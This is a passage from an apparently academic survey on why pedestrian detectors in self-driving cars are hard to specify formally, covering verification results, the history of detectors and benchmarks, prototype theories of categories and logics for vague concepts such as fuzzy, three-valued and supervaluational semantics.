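Ladner and colleagues also report correct answers separately from provably stable ones. One network trained for robustness correctly classified 83.54% of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It was both correct and provably stable on 66.04% of the images, for changes in pixel values of up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 6.58%. All these percentages depend on labels that people gave the images.

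The competition also includes networks for which engineers can write requirements without labelled examples. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs, unlike individual pixel values, already describe the state of the aircraft, so a requirement can specify a dangerous situation by giving a range for each input. Researchers wrote ten such requirements for the 45 networks.

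### Specifying part of the concept

Salay and Czarnecki's own remedy is to write down as much of the specification as possible. They would change ISO 26262 to require the strongest partial specification that engineers can find, along with requirements for the training and test data. In their notation, a specification for a function F consists of two conditions, pre and post:

for every input I: if I satisfies pre, then I and F(I) together satisfy post

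A complete specification permits exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one permits more than one for some inputs. Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing partial specifications from sufficient conditions such as Ped1, necessary conditions such as Ped2, invariances and several kinds of prior knowledge. For example, a pedestrian's shape must fit a certain outline, or a pedestrian must be within some distance of the road and not in a shop window, where the figure may be a mannequin. Engineers can use such rules to check training data, guide training, verify the finished network and catch suspicious outputs while the car is driving.

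These rules prevent false alarms much better than they prevent missed pedestrians. The height limit, the outline and the location rules restrict only "yes" answers, so a detector that always answers "no" satisfies all of them, as well as the invariances. That detector violates Ped1, but no program can check Ped1. The rules that a program can check are therefore the less important ones for the braking requirement.

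Invariances limit missed pedestrians when engineers combine them with labelled images. If an annotator has marked a pedestrian in a summer scene, the detector must still detect that pedestrian after a program adds snow. This requirement covers more varied changes than a box of width ε does, but both start from a person's label for one image.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues describe a more general form, semantic invariance, in which engineers divide the inputs into classes and require the same output for every input in a class. Engineers can define small classes, such as all slightly shifted versions of one photograph, but they still need a label for each class.

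### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues propose to "change the problem" by having engineers specify the behaviour of the whole system. They think a formal specification of the perception component may be unnecessary, and they expect the whole system to be easier to specify in many if not most cases.

Their standard example is automatic emergency braking. A camera sends images to a neural network, the network reports objects to a controller, and the controller operates the brakes. The car's new position then changes what the camera sees next. Seshia, Desai and colleagues write the requirement on this loop as

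G (car moving ⇒ dist(x_car, x_env) > Δ)

Here x_car is the position of the car, x_env is the position of an object in its surroundings, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula has no term for a kind of object or for the network. It replaces the difficult proposition p in G (p ⇒ b) with a distance.

Engineers can use such a requirement to work out which of the network's mistakes matter. The car in the earlier calculation, travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, needs about 23 metres to stop. If Δ is 2 metres, it must start to respond to a stationary object about 25 metres away. Suppose the object comes into view at 60 metres. The network can miss it for the next 35 metres, or about two and a half seconds, without violating the requirement, as long as it reports the object by 25 metres. Engineers looking for dangerous errors can therefore concentrate on images of objects near that distance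 and ignore harmless misses farther away.

This improves on local robustness, which treats all misclassifications alike. However, Seshia, Desai and colleagues describe the constraints derived in this way as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

The reason becomes clear when the constraint is written out. As before, let w be a state of the world, s(w) the sensor reading it produces and D the detector. The braking calculation requires that

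for every w with an object in the car's path at 25 metres or less: D(s(w)) = "object"

The condition on w is geometric, but the detector receives the sensor reading s(w). A proof therefore has to cover every reading that a world meeting the condition could produce, for objects of any shape and colour and in any light or weather that the requirement allows. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of s, which nobody has for a city street. Simulators, transformed photographs and labelled recordings provide examples of s(w) for testing, but they do not define the full set of possible readings.

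Seshia, Desai and colleagues suggest describing scenes by meaningful features, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and using a "rendering" procedure to turn each description into an image. They add that much work remains on both parts. One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks works this way on a small scale. A trained generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and the verifier checks that a second network's distance estimate is close to the original. A proof covers all pictures the generator produces from a given range of inputs, but it does not establish whether a real camera would record similar pictures.

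Engineers can avoid needing s by letting x_env stand for the position that the detector reports. The requirement then concerns only the planner and the brakes, and a verifier may well be able to prove it. But a car whose camera is covered, so that its detector reports no objects, would also satisfy it while driving into a wall. The original requirement rules that out because it refers to the wall itself.

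Seshia and colleagues propose that while the car is driving, it monitor the assumptions its proof depends on. In the braking example, one assumption is that the detector misses no object within 25 metres. A missed object does not appear in the detector's output, so the monitor would need other evidence about the road ahead to detect a violation.

The system-level approach also works better for requirements that involve no classification, such as keeping a minimum distance from everything. "Stop at a stop sign" and "do not enter a closed lane" are also requirements on the whole car, but they still contain the perceptual concepts that engineers could not define for the detector.

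## Why detectors are learned from examples and not programmed from definitions

For more than twenty years, researchers have built programs that find pedestrians in images and compared them on shared test sets. The results show how much of this task hand-written definitions can handle. Every detector they compared combines rules that people wrote with numbers that a program fitted to labelled images, in proportions that changed over time.

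### Gradient histograms

In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published a detector based on histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG. It works on a window 64 pixels wide and 128 tall, an upright frame that suits a standing person. At each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness I of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and does the same vertically:

gx = I(x+1, y) − I(x−1, y), gy = I(x, y+1) − I(x, y−1)

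If the left neighbour has a brightness of 40, the right one 100, and the neighbours above and below 70 each, then gx is 60 and gy is 0. The brightness changes only from left to right, as it does at the vertical edge of a sleeve. The strength of the edge is √(gx² + gy²), which is 60 here.

The program divides the window into 128 cells of 8 by 8 pixels. In each cell, it adds up the edge strengths within each of nine ranges of direction. It then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of four and rescales each block so that strong contrast in one place does not dominate. There are 105 blocks of 36 numbers each, so the window becomes a list of 3,780 numbers, h₁ to h₃₇₈₀.

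People wrote all of these steps, and the steps solve a real problem. Adding 20 to every pixel value, as in the earlier example of changing sunlight, leaves the differences between neighbours the same. But the steps contain almost nothing about people, and they work equally well for bicycles. The pedestrian comes in only with the final formula:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₇₈₀h₃₇₈₀ + b

The program reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds a cut-off. A fitting procedure called a support vector machine chooses the weights w and the constant b to separate labelled windows with a pedestrian from windows without one by the widest possible margin. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2020) describes a common refinement: developers collect the background windows that are hardest for the detector to classify, then fit it again with those included.

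### Deformable part models

A single template copes badly with changes of pose, because the edges of a striding leg fall in different cells from those of a straight one. Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues addressed this with the deformable part model, which they developed between 2008 and 2010. It has one coarse template for the whole body, called the root, and several finer templates for parts that can move. The version in Cao and colleagues' survey has six parts. For each position of the root, the program computes

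score = root match + Σᵢ maxₚ [matchᵢ(p) − costᵢ(p)] + b

Here matchᵢ(p) measures how well part i fits the image at position p, and costᵢ(p) is a penalty that grows as the part moves away from its usual place. Suppose a part has a match score of 0.8 at its usual place and 1.5 a little to the left, where the penalty is 0.3. The program places the part on the left, because 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 is more than 0.8.

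This is the closest that a working detector has come to Ped1, the definition by legs, arms, torso and head, but its formula has no symbol for a leg or a head. People chose the number of parts and decided that moving a part from its usual place would lower the score. Annotators drew boxes around whole people, not around parts, so the training program alternated between placing the parts where they fitted best and refitting the templates to those placements. The program learned from the data what each part looks like, where it usually sits and how much the score falls as it moves away. A person can recognise a head and shoulders in a finished template, but these are names for patterns that the fitting produced.

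### Deep networks

Deep networks also learn the edge measurements from examples. Their early layers apply small grids of weights across the image to compute weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. Dalal and Triggs's subtraction uses such a grid, with weights −1, 0 and 1. Training sets these weights along with those in the later layers. People still choose the arrangement of the layers, the penalty for errors and the labelled images.

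Developers sometimes also build a fact about pedestrians into a detector. *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, reports that the boxes around pedestrians in street video are typically 0.41 times as wide as they are tall. When Cao and colleagues built this ratio and suitable sizes into a general-purpose object detector, the share of pedestrians it missed on CityPersons fell from 14.81% to 14.26%. An earlier change made better use of the labels by skipping, in training, regions that annotators had marked "ignore". That change had lowered the share from 18.11% to 14.81%, a drop six times as large as the one from the hand-written fact.

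### Results on the Caltech benchmark

Researchers have compared all three kinds of detector on the Caltech Pedestrian benchmark, which is based on Dollár and colleagues' ten hours of video of driving around Los Angeles. Annotators spent about 400 hours drawing 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 people. The usual test covers people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Raising a detector's cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so the benchmark averages the miss rate over settings that range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

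The first five rows below come from *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (Benenson, Omran and colleagues, 2015), which lists results for more than 40 detectors. The last row comes from *Pedestrian Detection with Autoregressive Network Phases* (2018). INRIA is an older collection of photographs from cities, beaches and mountains.

| Detector | Training images | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
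| Gradient histograms (2005) | INRIA | 68.46% |
| Deformable part model (2010) | INRIA | 63.26% |
| Network working on raw pixels (2013) | INRIA | 77.20% |
| Part model that also uses nearby cars (2013) | Caltech and others | 37.64% |
| SDN, a deep network (2014) | Caltech | 37.87% |
| AR-Ped, a deep network (2018) | Caltech | 6.45% |

Part of the improvement in the table comes from the choice of training images. Benenson and colleagues trained one detector, which used hand-designed edge and colour measurements, on each collection in turn. With the same measurements, it missed 50.17% of the Caltech pedestrians after training on INRIA and 34.81% after training on Caltech. Learning also did not always beat hand-designed measurements, since the raw-pixel network did worse than gradient histograms with the same training images.

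Benenson and colleagues credited most of the decade's progress in pedestrian detection to better measurements, which people had designed mainly by trial and error. In their experiments, which all used Caltech training images, a detector that compared the brightness of rectangles missed 89.06% of pedestrians, and one that used edge directions and colour missed 34.56%.

However, edge directions and colours, the hand-designed measurements that helped, describe images in general. Hand-written knowledge about pedestrians in particular added little. One detector with measurements designed around the shape of a pedestrian missed 34.60%, compared with 34.81% for the detector without them. Models that divided a pedestrian into parts regularly did worse than single templates, and Benenson and colleagues saw no clear need for parts except to handle people who are partly hidden. After 2014, deep networks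 replaced the hand-designed measurements of images too. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the best detector with hand-designed measurements misses 18.5%, almost three times AR-Ped's miss rate.

Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, measured how well people do on the same test. Experts marked the pedestrians in single frames, shown in random order without the surrounding video. Two annotators both marked a sample of about 10% of the images, and their results agreed except for one box. People can evidently apply the concept very consistently without a written rule for it. When set to find about 95% of pedestrians, the best detectors of 2015 made ten times as many errors as the experts. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) reported in *Pedestrian Detection* that detectors were approaching human performance on some benchmarks.

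By then, label errors had become a noticeable part of the score. The Caltech annotators had drawn boxes in some frames and used software to fill in the frames between, but the software did not account for the way people bob up and down as they walk. AR-Ped scores 6.45% on the original labels and 4.36% on Zhang and colleagues' corrected labels. Cao and colleagues list a network that reaches 2.3% on the corrected labels, and they consider the benchmark nearly saturated.

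That applies only to people in plain view. AR-Ped misses 48.8% of those who are 35% to 80% hidden. Research in 2025 therefore paid more attention to which people detectors miss. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, argue that the usual test subsets reveal too little about performance in actual driving, and they propose sorting the errors into categories by rule. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors trained on CityPersons miss people more often when their legs are together or they are side-on to the camera. Both findings matter for braking, because people waiting at a crossing often stand with their legs together, and people crossing in front of the car are side-on to the camera. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed low scores for side views in 2016 and suspected that the cause was the training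 images, in which most people walk along the pavement parallel to the car.

### Why a training set is not a specification

Training starts with N images x₁ to x_N and their labels y₁ to y_N. It searches for weights θ that make the total penalty small:

L(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f_θ(x_N), y_N)

Training minimizes the sum of L, the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer, over N labelled images. The resulting boundary divides the space of all possible images into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", but the training data contain only N of them. If a copy of the detector gives the opposite answer for one image outside the training set and is otherwise identical, both detectors have the same total penalty, so the training data cannot determine which is right about that image. In practice, the design of the network and the search procedure determine the detector's answer, which nobody has checked.

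A specification such as "detect every pedestrian, seen from any side" applies to side views even if nobody has photographed one. But a training set with few side views does little to determine how the detector behaves on them.

Checking a network against its own training labels is circular. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a trained model is "correct by construction" on its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. A program that stored every training image with its label, and answered "no pedestrian" for any other image, would pass this check perfectly but miss every pedestrian in new images.

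Developers therefore test on images that they kept out of training. The network could not have memorised the answers for these images, so the results are evidence of how well it performs, but only for similar images. When Hasan and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, specialised pedestrian detectors did considerably worse, even when the datasets looked alike. More varied training images reduce the problem. A general object detector trained on two collections of web and surveillance images missed 12.8% of the pedestrians in CityPersons, compared with 11.2% for the same type of detector trained on CityPersons itself. This is encouraging, but it is an average over 500 images and does not limit how many errors the detector could make on a street where it hasn't been tested.

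The labels also determine which concept the network learns. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, the Caltech annotators marked a person walking through an enclosed corridor above the street as a pedestrian. Training on that label penalizes a detector for ignoring someone no car can hit.

### Signs and markings that people designed

Salay and Czarnecki say developers should check, before training anything, whether they can specify the safety requirement completely, and should write an ordinary program if they can. Developers can't completely specify "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". They are much more likely to succeed with stop signs and lane markings, because people designed those to a published standard.

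In the United States, a stop sign is a red octagon with a white border and the word STOP in white. If W is the distance between opposite sides and the centre is at (0, 0), the octagon consists of all points with

|x| ≤ W/2, |y| ≤ W/2 and |x| + |y| ≤ W/√2

Xie and colleagues were too pessimistic about a pixel formula for a clean stop sign in good light. Broken lane lines are just as regular as stop signs, normally with painted segments 10 feet long and gaps of 30 feet. But nobody can write such a formula for the outline of a person.

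Camera geometry can translate some of this definition into pixels. The camera in the Caltech recordings has a focal length of about 1,000 pixels, so a sign 0.75 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres appears 1,000 × 0.75 / 50 = 15 pixels wide. If the sign turns 60 degrees away from the camera, it appears about half as wide. A program can calculate this change, but an octagon 7 pixels wide and 15 pixels tall looks much like an oval.

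Wear and occlusion are harder to define. The standard fixes the colour of a new sign, but an old one may have faded to pink, and a low sun changes the pixel values of both. An engineer could set a limit on the shade, but the standard gives no point at which a fading sign stops being a stop sign. A rule for signs partly covered by a branch might require five of the eight sides to be visible, yet a driver can recognise the sign from a red corner and the letters "ST". Lane markings wear away too, and at roadworks the old lines may show beside the new ones. Both sets can have the correct width and spacing, so the program also needs information about which set is in force.

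No description of a stop sign's appearance can distinguish a real sign from a billboard advertisement that shows one at full size, with the right shape, colours and lettering. Drivers should ignore the sign in the advertisement. A real sign counts because a road authority put it there to direct the traffic on that road. The car could check a map of official signs, but it must also obey a road worker's hand-held stop sign, which is not on the map.

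## Family resemblance and prototypes: categories without definitions

A road authority specifies what a stop sign looks like, but no such specification exists for pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki connect this gap to how people form categories. They cite evidence that rules, such as necessary and sufficient conditions, can only partly specify human categories, which also need examples. Philosophers and psychologists had studied such categories for decades before anyone tried to verify a pedestrian detector.

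### Wittgenstein on games

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known argument that a word can work without a definition. In sections 65 to 71 he considers what all games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it cannot win or lose. Chess takes far more skill than ring-a-ring-a-roses. Wittgenstein tells his readers to look at the cases instead of assuming that they must share a feature. He thinks they will find many overlapping similarities, which he calls family resemblances. Members of a family may share a build, an eye colour or a way of walking in various combinations, with no single trait common to all of them.

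Wittgenstein considers the objection that all games do have something in common, since each has at least one feature from a long list. He dismisses this as playing with words. A formal verifier could use such a list as a definition, because features joined by "or" make a logical formula, but nobody has the complete list.

Wittgenstein considers another objection, which he associates with the logician Gottlob Frege, that a concept without a sharp boundary is no concept at all. He answers that "stand roughly there", said while pointing, is a usable instruction. People can draw an exact boundary for a special purpose, such as defining a pace as 75 centimetres, but they could use the word before that. Waymo's rule that a person on an electric kick scooter counts as a pedestrian is such a boundary.

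The argument shows that people can use "game" competently without a definition and that several obvious definitions fail, but it doesn't prove that no definition exists. The philosopher Bernard Suits later proposed defining game-playing as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Resemblance alone also doesn't set the limits of a category. A walker resembles a mannequin, a mannequin resembles a coat stand, and a coat stand resembles a small tree, so a usable rule has to specify which resemblances count and how much resemblance is enough.

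### Measuring family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether everyday categories have the structure that Wittgenstein described. They took six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and chose 20 members of each, from obvious ones such as "car" to marginal ones such as "elevator". Each of 400 students received six item names, one per category, and had a minute and a half to list each item's attributes. Twenty students described each item. Two judges then deleted clearly false attributes and added obvious ones that no student had listed for that item.

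Each attribute a received a weight n(a), the number of items in the category that had it. The family resemblance score of an item x was the sum of these weights:

F(x) = Σ n(a), over all attributes a of x

An item with three attributes, shared by 15, 9 and 1 of the 20 members, would score 25. Other people had already rated each item's typicality, meaning how well it fitted their idea of the category. The rankings by F and by typicality were very similar, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 means identical rankings.

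Four categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and two had none. Some of the shared attributes could not define their category, since "you eat it" applies to fruit but also to bread. However, the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis think this explains why people feel sure that a category has a common core even when they cannot name it, because people who hear "vehicle" think of cars and trucks.

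Correlations like these cannot show that overlapping attributes make an item typical, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories. One consisted of six strings of letters:

JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

No letter occurs in all six strings, and the first and last share none. Students saw the strings with their letters shuffled and learned to tell them from six others. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the two middle strings, which overlap most with the rest, and 5.5 on the two outer ones. After practice they recognised the middle strings in 560 milliseconds and the outer ones in 692. So people can learn a category with no feature common to all its members, and overlap makes a member easier to learn. A rule with "or" would also have separated the two sets, because the other six strings used none of the same ten letters.

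The results for vehicles and fruit do not apply directly to pedestrians. In pictures from narrower categories, such as cars and chairs, Rosch and Mervis found many attributes that all the members shared. "Pedestrian" is probably closer to "car" than to "vehicle", since almost every pedestrian has a head and a torso. But their pictures showed whole, recognisable objects, whereas in street images other objects often hide part of a pedestrian, so a feature that nearly all pedestrians have can still be missing from many images of them.

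### Disagreement about borderline members

If a category has no agreed definition, people may disagree about borderline cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first thing belonged to the second category, then repeated the questions in a later session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. On items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often contradicted their own earlier answers.

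Hampton (1998) reanalysed 482 of these pairs in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. For 324 of them, between 5% and 95% of students said "yes". The lists contained many doubtful items, so the proportion of such pairs is a poor guide to ordinary street scenes, where Zhang and colleagues' annotators almost always agreed about pedestrians.

No formula can match both answers of a student who says "yes" to bookends in one session and "no" in the next. An engineer can choose one answer by convention, or use a logic that allows degrees of truth or a third truth value.

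### A prototype rule and an exemplar rule

Psychologists have written down exact rules that could produce such categories. A prototype is a summary of the typical member, and a prototype rule compares each new case with it. In Hampton's account, the rule needs a set of attributes, a measure of similarity and a threshold. In the simplest version, fᵢ(x) is 1 if x has feature i and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the weight of that feature, and x belongs to the category if

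w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x) ≥ t

An exemplar rule uses no summary. It compares the new case with remembered cases and adds up the similarities. The standard version is the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. If d(x, e) is the distance between a new case x and a stored case e, their similarity is

s(x, e) = exp(−c · d(x, e))

where c determines how fast similarity falls with distance. The probability that a person puts x in category A is the summed similarity of x to the stored members of A, divided by its summed similarity to all stored cases.

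Suppose an engineer adopts a convention that counts walkers, wheelchair users and people on kick scooters as pedestrians, and describes each case by four yes-or-no features. Movement is better evidence of a living person than shape or place, so "moves along the ground" and "head or arms move" each get a weight of 2, and "upright human outline" and "on the pavement or a crossing" each get 1. The threshold is 3. For the exemplar rule, d is the number of features on which two cases differ, c is set so that similarity halves with each difference, and the stored examples are the four cases.

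| Case | Upright outline | Moves along | Head or arms move | On pavement or crossing | Prototype score | Exemplar probability of "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker with hands in pockets | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 | 0.87 |
| Wheelchair user waiting at the kerb | no | no | yes | yes | 3 | 0.90 |
| Kick-scooter rider on the road | yes | yes | no | no | 3 | 0.76 |
| Mannequin in a shop window | yes | no | no | no | 1 | 0.47 |

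The three people have no feature in common, yet both rules classify them as pedestrians and exclude the mannequin (with a cut-off of 0.5 for the exemplar rule). Under the exemplar rule, for example, the scooter rider has a similarity of 1 to its own stored case, 1/2 to the walker, 1/16 to the wheelchair user and 1/2 to the mannequin. The three similarities to pedestrians add up to 1.5625, and dividing by the total of 2.0625 gives 0.76.

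The rules do less well on new cases. A person standing motionless on the pavement has an upright outline and the right location, which gives a prototype score of only 2, so the car would miss them. Lowering the threshold to 2 would include this person, but also a shop mannequin placed on the pavement. The mannequin and the person have the same four answers, so no rule over these features can separate them.

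The exemplar rule gives the motionless person a probability of 0.67. If the engineer stores two more examples of mannequins in shop windows, the probability for the same person drops to 0.40. The result depends on which examples someone happened to collect, as it does for a trained detector.

A dog trotting along the pavement and turning its head gets a prototype score of 5, higher than any of the people score. An engineer could add a feature for "body on four legs" with a weight of −4, which lowers the dog's score to 1. The negative weight agrees with another finding of Rosch and Mervis, that the most typical cars share the fewest attributes with the rival categories of trucks, buses and motorcycles. The exemplar rule gives the dog 0.93, and storing one such dog as a non-pedestrian lowers this to 0.45.

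### Typical odd numbers

The psychological evidence for prototypes relies heavily on typicality, which is a poor test of whether a category has a definition. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) repeated earlier typicality experiments with sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables, and added the well-defined categories "odd number", "even number", "female" and "plane geometry figure". People rated some members of the well-defined categories as better examples than others, and they were faster to confirm that the better examples belonged. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) reports that participants rated 8 a better even number than 34. When asked directly, the participants said that evenness is not a matter of degree, but they then gave graded ratings.

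So graded ratings do not show that a category lacks a definition. This objection applies less to the rest of the evidence. Almost no attribute was listed for every member of a category, and adults are unlikely to change their minds between two sessions about whether 34 is even.

Laurence and Margolis suggest that typicality reflects how many of the usual signs of membership a thing has, and that people need not think those signs are what make it a member. Some psychologists have built this into a dual theory, in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for quick identification. For example, people use grey hair and glasses to spot a grandmother, but she is one because she is the mother of a parent. Laurence and Margolis object that for most concepts the core would need a definition, and nobody has been able to find one.

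"Pedestrian" may be one of the exceptions, since the definition in *Mixed Signals*, people travelling on foot, could serve as a core. But "person" and "on foot" are themselves perceptual concepts, whereas a program can directly check whether a number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2.

### Combined concepts

Requirements often combine concepts, but the prototypes of those concepts are hard to combine. Laurence and Margolis list "not a wolf" and "frog or lamp" among the concepts that have no prototype, because the things they cover are too varied to have a typical member. They report the psychologist Edward Smith's reply that prototype theory was never meant to cover arbitrary classes. They answer that people can still think about such classes, so some other account must explain how.

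A verifier can avoid much of this problem by combining the answers instead of the prototypes. If a prototype rule determines whether x is a pedestrian, then "x is not a pedestrian" is true whenever the rule returns "no", and nobody needs a typical non-pedestrian. The requirement G (p ⇒ b) treats p this way. The method fails for phrases whose meaning is not a simple combination of their parts. The concept "closed lane", for example, needs features of its own, such as cones, barriers or an illuminated cross, because a lane is not closed in the way a door is.

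### Hidden natures

Similarity may also be the wrong basis for membership. Laurence and Margolis recount Armstrong and colleagues' point that a tame, toothless, albino tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Hampton describes a 1989 experiment in which Lance Rips told people about a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals had turned into something like an insect. People judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. If membership depended only on similarity, the two judgements should have agreed.

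Hampton found weaknesses in the design. For example, the same people gave all the judgements about a creature, which might have encouraged them to vary their answers. In earlier work, he had described to participants the offspring of two zebras that looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra, so most put appearance and behaviour ahead of parentage.

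In his reanalysis of the 482 word pairs, typicality predicted most of the yes-or-no answers well, with a correlation of about 0.9, but 36 pairs clearly departed from the pattern. Fewer students called whales, porpoises and seals fish than the typicality ratings predicted, presumably because the students knew that these animals only look like fish.

Hampton's main defence of prototype theory is that a prototype can include features that nobody can see, such as parentage, internal organs or function. This may save the theory as an account of how people think, but it does not help a car classify what its camera records. The feature "is alive" would separate the motionless person from the mannequin on the pavement, but the camera does not measure it.

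### Choosing the features

A category without a definition can still have an exact formula. Once the features, weights and threshold are fixed, the prototype rule compares a weighted sum with the threshold, which a verifier can handle easily. Dalal and Triggs's detector has this form, with edge measurements as its features. An exemplar rule is equally exact once its features, distance and stored cases are fixed. Family resemblance alone therefore does not explain why "pedestrian" has no usable formula over pixels.

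The difficulty then lies in choosing the features. Laurence and Margolis illustrate a similarity measure with six features of birds: flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. Each feature an animal has adds 1, and each one it lacks subtracts 1. A robin scores 6 and a chicken −4. A small insect-eating bat, which they do not discuss, would score 0, so no threshold includes the chicken and excludes the bat. Adding "has feathers" with a weight of 5 fixes this without changing the form of the rule, because the chicken then scores 1 and the bat −5.

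A camera outputs pixel values, not features such as "has feathers" or "upright human outline", and distances between raw pixel values do not track similarity in concept. The remaining option is to use features that a network has learned. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do this in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. Their Embedding Temporal Logic defines a predicate by distance from reference images, but they warn that closeness between learned features may not match the intended concept.

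## Logics for borderline cases: fuzzy, three-valued and supervaluational semantics

Whatever features a rule uses, an exact threshold draws a sharp line through a concept that has none. Suppose a 90-frame clip shows a cyclist slowing down, getting off and walking away from the bicycle. The person is a cyclist in frame 1 and a pedestrian in frame 90. But neighbouring frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and look almost identical, so it seems absurd to say that the person stopped being a cyclist between frames 46 and 47.

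That reluctance leads to a paradox:

- In frame 1, the person is a cyclist.
- For every n from 1 to 89, if the person is a cyclist in frame n, the person is a cyclist in frame n + 1.
- Therefore, the person is a cyclist in frame 90.

Both premises look true and the reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is false. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap because the original version concerns how many grains of wheat make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Such an argument needs an ordered series in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a predicate that is true of the first member and false of the last. Many such series occur on streets, as when a stop sign fades over the years or workers reopen a closed lane by removing the cones one at a time.

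A concept is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method of inquiry would settle, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could. A dim shape 80 metres away in fog is a relative borderline case of "pedestrian", because a closer look would settle it. Frame 47 is an absolute one, because anyone can already see where the person's feet are and more pixels would not help.

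The requirement G (p ⇒ b) cannot represent a borderline case, since p must be true or false at every moment. Logicians have developed several alternatives, and engineers have adapted some of them for machines.

### Degrees of truth

Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. A thing belongs to a fuzzy set to some degree between 0 and 1, and the same number serves as the degree of truth of the statement that it belongs. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, call this the dominant approach to vagueness among computer scientists. If v(A) is the degree of truth of A, the usual rules are

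v(not A) = 1 − v(A)
v(A and B) = the smaller of v(A) and v(B)
v(A or B) = the larger of v(A) and v(B)

Another set of rules carries the name of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz:

v(A and B) = max(0, v(A) + v(B) − 1)
v(A or B) = min(1, v(A) + v(B))
v(if A then B) = min(1, 1 − v(A) + v(B))

If the degree of truth of "the person is a cyclist" falls evenly from 1 in frame 1 of the film to 0 in frame 90, it drops by 1/89 per frame. By Łukasiewicz's last rule, each statement "if a cyclist in frame n, then a cyclist in frame n + 1" is then true to degree 1 − 1/89, or about 0.989, which explains why every step looks acceptable. The shortfalls add up to 1 over the 89 steps, so the conclusion can be completely false.

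### A third truth value

The American logician Stephen Kleene added a single value, "unknown" (U), to true (T) and false (F). His "strong" rules put the values in the order F, U, T. "And" takes the lower value, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps T and F but leaves U alone. "If A then B" means "not A, or B". The cases that involve U are:

| A | B | A and B | A or B | If A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
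| T | U | U | T | U |
| F | U | F | U | T |
| U | T | U | T | T |
| U | F | F | U | U |
| U | U | U | U | U |

A compound statement is true or false whenever its known parts determine its value. For example, "A and B" is false if B is false, whatever the value of A. Zadeh's minimum and maximum operations give these truth tables if U stands for 0.5.

Bellanger, Garoche and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Proved Formal Specification and Verification of STL Operators as Synchronous Observers*, point out that Kleene's three-valued logic differs from Łukasiewicz's mainly in how it treats "if A then B" when both parts are unknown. Łukasiewicz's logic makes the statement true, while Kleene's makes it unknown. Under Kleene's rule, even "if the person is a cyclist, the person is a cyclist" is unknown in frame 47. In the sorites argument, Kleene's rules make the second premise unknown instead of true,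 so the argument does not prove its conclusion.

### Truth on every sharpening

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, takes a different approach, called supervaluation. He treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. In one artificial example, a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, which leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. Someone could complete the definition by calling these numbers nice or not nice without contradicting it.

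A sharpening is one acceptable way of drawing an exact boundary. It must leave the clear cases as they are, and every statement is either true or false within it. Fine calls a vague statement true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither otherwise.

Suppose the acceptable sharpenings of "cyclist" place the last cyclist frame anywhere from 40 to 55. Every sharpening has a last cyclist frame, so the second premise of the sorites argument is false, but no single step is false. For example, "If frame 46 shows a cyclist, then frame 47 does too" fails only on the sharpening where 46 is the last cyclist frame, so it is neither true nor false.

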